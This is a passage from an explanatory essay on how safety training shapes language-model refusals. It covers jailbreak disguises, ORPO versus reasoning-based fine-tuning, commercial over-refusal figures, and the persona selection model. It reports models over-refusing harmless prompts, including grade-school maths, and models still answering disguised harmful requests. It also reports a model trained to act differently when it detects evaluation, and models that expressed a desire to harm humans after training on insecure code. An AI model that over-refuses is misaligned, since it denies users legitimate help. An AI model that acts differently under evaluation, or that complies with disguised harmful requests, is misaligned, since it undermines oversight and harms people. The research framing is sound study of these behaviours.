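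Pan and colleagues measured how many examples of each disguise a model needs before it refuses harmful requests in that disguise. For one disguise, 10 examples brought the share of requests the model answered from 61% to zero. For another, it took 160 examples to bring the share from 82% to 5%. When a language model had reworded the requests to avoid the cues behind earlier refusals, the trained model still answered 30% of them after 160 examples. A model that refused because of the harm should not need a new batch of examples for each way of phrasing it. But some of the reworded requests may have become vaguer or milder, which would make answering them less of a failure.

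### Training on reasons

Nguyen and colleagues' models provide a second test of generalization. The table gives the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests that each model answered.

| | Before safety training | Plain SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

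Reasoning had reduced over-refusal in all three models but made little difference here. ORPO did far better without any written reasons, although every model trained with it still refused about a third of XSTest's safe prompts. ORPO also used different training data (11,179 prompts built around BeaverTails, a safety dataset), so the method may not explain all of the improvement.

So training on reasons mostly taught these models not to refuse harmless requests. If it had taught them a general concept of harm, one would expect more improvement on disguised harmful requests. The reasons may also have helped for other causes, for example by giving the model more text to write before its final answer. GPT-4o wrote all of them from a single prompt, which Nguyen and colleagues say makes it hard to control for their length and style. A useful control would be to train models on equally long reasoning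 that is irrelevant to the request.

Including reasoning in SFT may also have lowered Gemma's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On 200 questions, Gemma scored 53% to 55% after plain SFT and 40% to 44% after SFT with reasoning.

Developers can also train a model on a written description of how the assistant should behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Similarly, Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that it has a particular coding habit only when it is being evaluated. The model then adopted the habit when it could tell it was being evaluated.

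Descriptions have the advantage of naming the intended feature, which a model would otherwise have to infer from examples. A model can answer in German without judging the request, but how well it follows a description telling it to refuse harmful requests still depends on how well it can recognise them.

### Over-refusal in commercial models

The small open models in most of these experiments refused a third or more of XSTest's safe prompts after safety training. The leading commercial models seem to do much better. Their developers mean roughly the same thing by over-refusal. Anthropic defines it as refusing to respond to benign prompts, and OpenAI uses an automatic grader to check whether the model complied with benign requests, on a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set.

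In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Its September card reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. These are verbal descriptions, so they can't be compared directly with XSTest percentages, but "rarely" is far below the 60% that plain SFT produced in Llama.

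In November, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, whose cybersecurity and biology safeguards produce fewer unnecessary blocks, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests. This figure compares the safeguards of two versions and doesn't measure the share of harmless questions that the model declines.

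A single rate may also hide differences between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk and to refuse requests on a broader range of dual-use subjects from them. The same question can therefore get an answer for one user and a refusal for another.

Low over-refusal is equally consistent with these models having learned the concept of harm and with developers having trained them on many harmless questions that contain alarming words. Enough counterexamples of that kind will stop a model from relying on a known proxy, as the added sentence pairs did for BERT on HANS, and the model will then score well on tests that use the same proxy. These tests also cover only harmless requests that sound harmful. A developer can lower over-refusal by making the model more willing to answer everything, and Mythos 5.1's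 worse results on harmful requests are consistent with a small shift of that kind.

Cues that nobody thought to train against are a better test. For example, a blank white image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse many more harmless requests, which is evidence against the idea that refusal in commercial models depends only on harm. A blank image should not affect refusals in a model that has a sound concept of harm and properly bases its refusals on it.

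### The persona selection model

The accounts so far treat fine-tuning as a choice between features of the request, but Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, treat it as a choice between characters. To predict text well, a pretrained model has to learn how many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines behave. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They do not claim the idea is original, and they are unsure how complete an explanation it is.

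The account turns each training example into evidence about the Assistant, through the question "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" In the language of probability, this is

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) · P(y₁ | x₁, character) · P(y₂ | x₂, character) · …

where P(character) is how plausible that character was as the Assistant before fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues do not work through refusals in this way, but the imagined refusal dataset shows what would follow. Take two characters, one who judges whether a request would hurt somebody and one who is nervous about anything that sounds alarming. Both refuse to explain how to blow up a house and both explain how to bake bread, so thousands of such examples leave the odds between them where they began. The result then depends on which character pretraining made the more likely Assistant.

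The training data could also include the balloon question with a helpful answer. If the careful judge would give that answer 90% of the time and the nervous character 10% of the time, each such example multiplies the odds in favour of the judge by 9, and three multiply them by 729. The judge also refuses the email question, so counterexamples about balloons would improve behaviour on harmful requests that sound innocent. The grid alone does not imply this improvement. The percentages are invented, and real training is not an exact calculation of this kind.

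The persona account makes some predictions that the shortcut account does not:

- Training in one area should change unrelated behaviour, because a character's traits go together.
- The same response should have different effects if the prompt makes it say something different about the character.
- Statements about the Assistant should change its behaviour without any examples, as they did for Pangolin.

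Evidence for the first prediction comes from experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm humans. Evidence for the second comes from inoculation prompting, which keeps the same insecure code in the training data but changes the prompts so that the user explicitly asks for it. The model then does not become broadly misaligned. On the persona account, writing bad code on request is ordinary obedience, so it isn't evidence of malice.

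But a simpler explanation of inoculation is that a model that follows instructions is already likely to write insecure code when the prompt asks for it, so its error on the example is small and training changes it little. Gradient starvation works on the same principle. To test this explanation, a researcher could match the training error across the two kinds of prompt and see whether later behaviour still differs.

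Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the models. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, usually still work on a post-trained model when trained only on the pretrained one, so post-training seems to keep most of the model's existing concepts. Features for sycophancy or sarcasm that activate on people showing those traits in pretraining text also produce the traits in the Assistant when researchers inject them. This is evidence that fine-tuning can draw on characters from pretraining, but it does not show that refusal training in particular draws on a character with a good sense of harm.

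Several refusal results are hard to explain as the model taking on a character. The VLGuard-trained model refused harmless questions because they opened with "share", and Xue and colleagues' model refused grade-school maths problems. It is hard to think of a person who would do either. Bare refusals might instead select one of the many obstinate machines in pretraining text that follow rules blindly. But a theory with that many characters to choose from can fit almost any result after the fact, and the shortcut account has the same weakness.

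The shortcut and persona accounts make different predictions about an experiment that a developer could run cheaply. The developer would write two sets of refusals for one set of prompts, one curt and bureaucratic and the other considerate, refusing the same requests in both. The shortcut account predicts the same over-refusal from both sets, because it depends only on the features of the requests and their correlation with refusal, which are identical. The persona account predicts that the considerate refusals will produce a model that is better at telling the balloon request from the house request and kinder when a user asks for advice on something unrelated.
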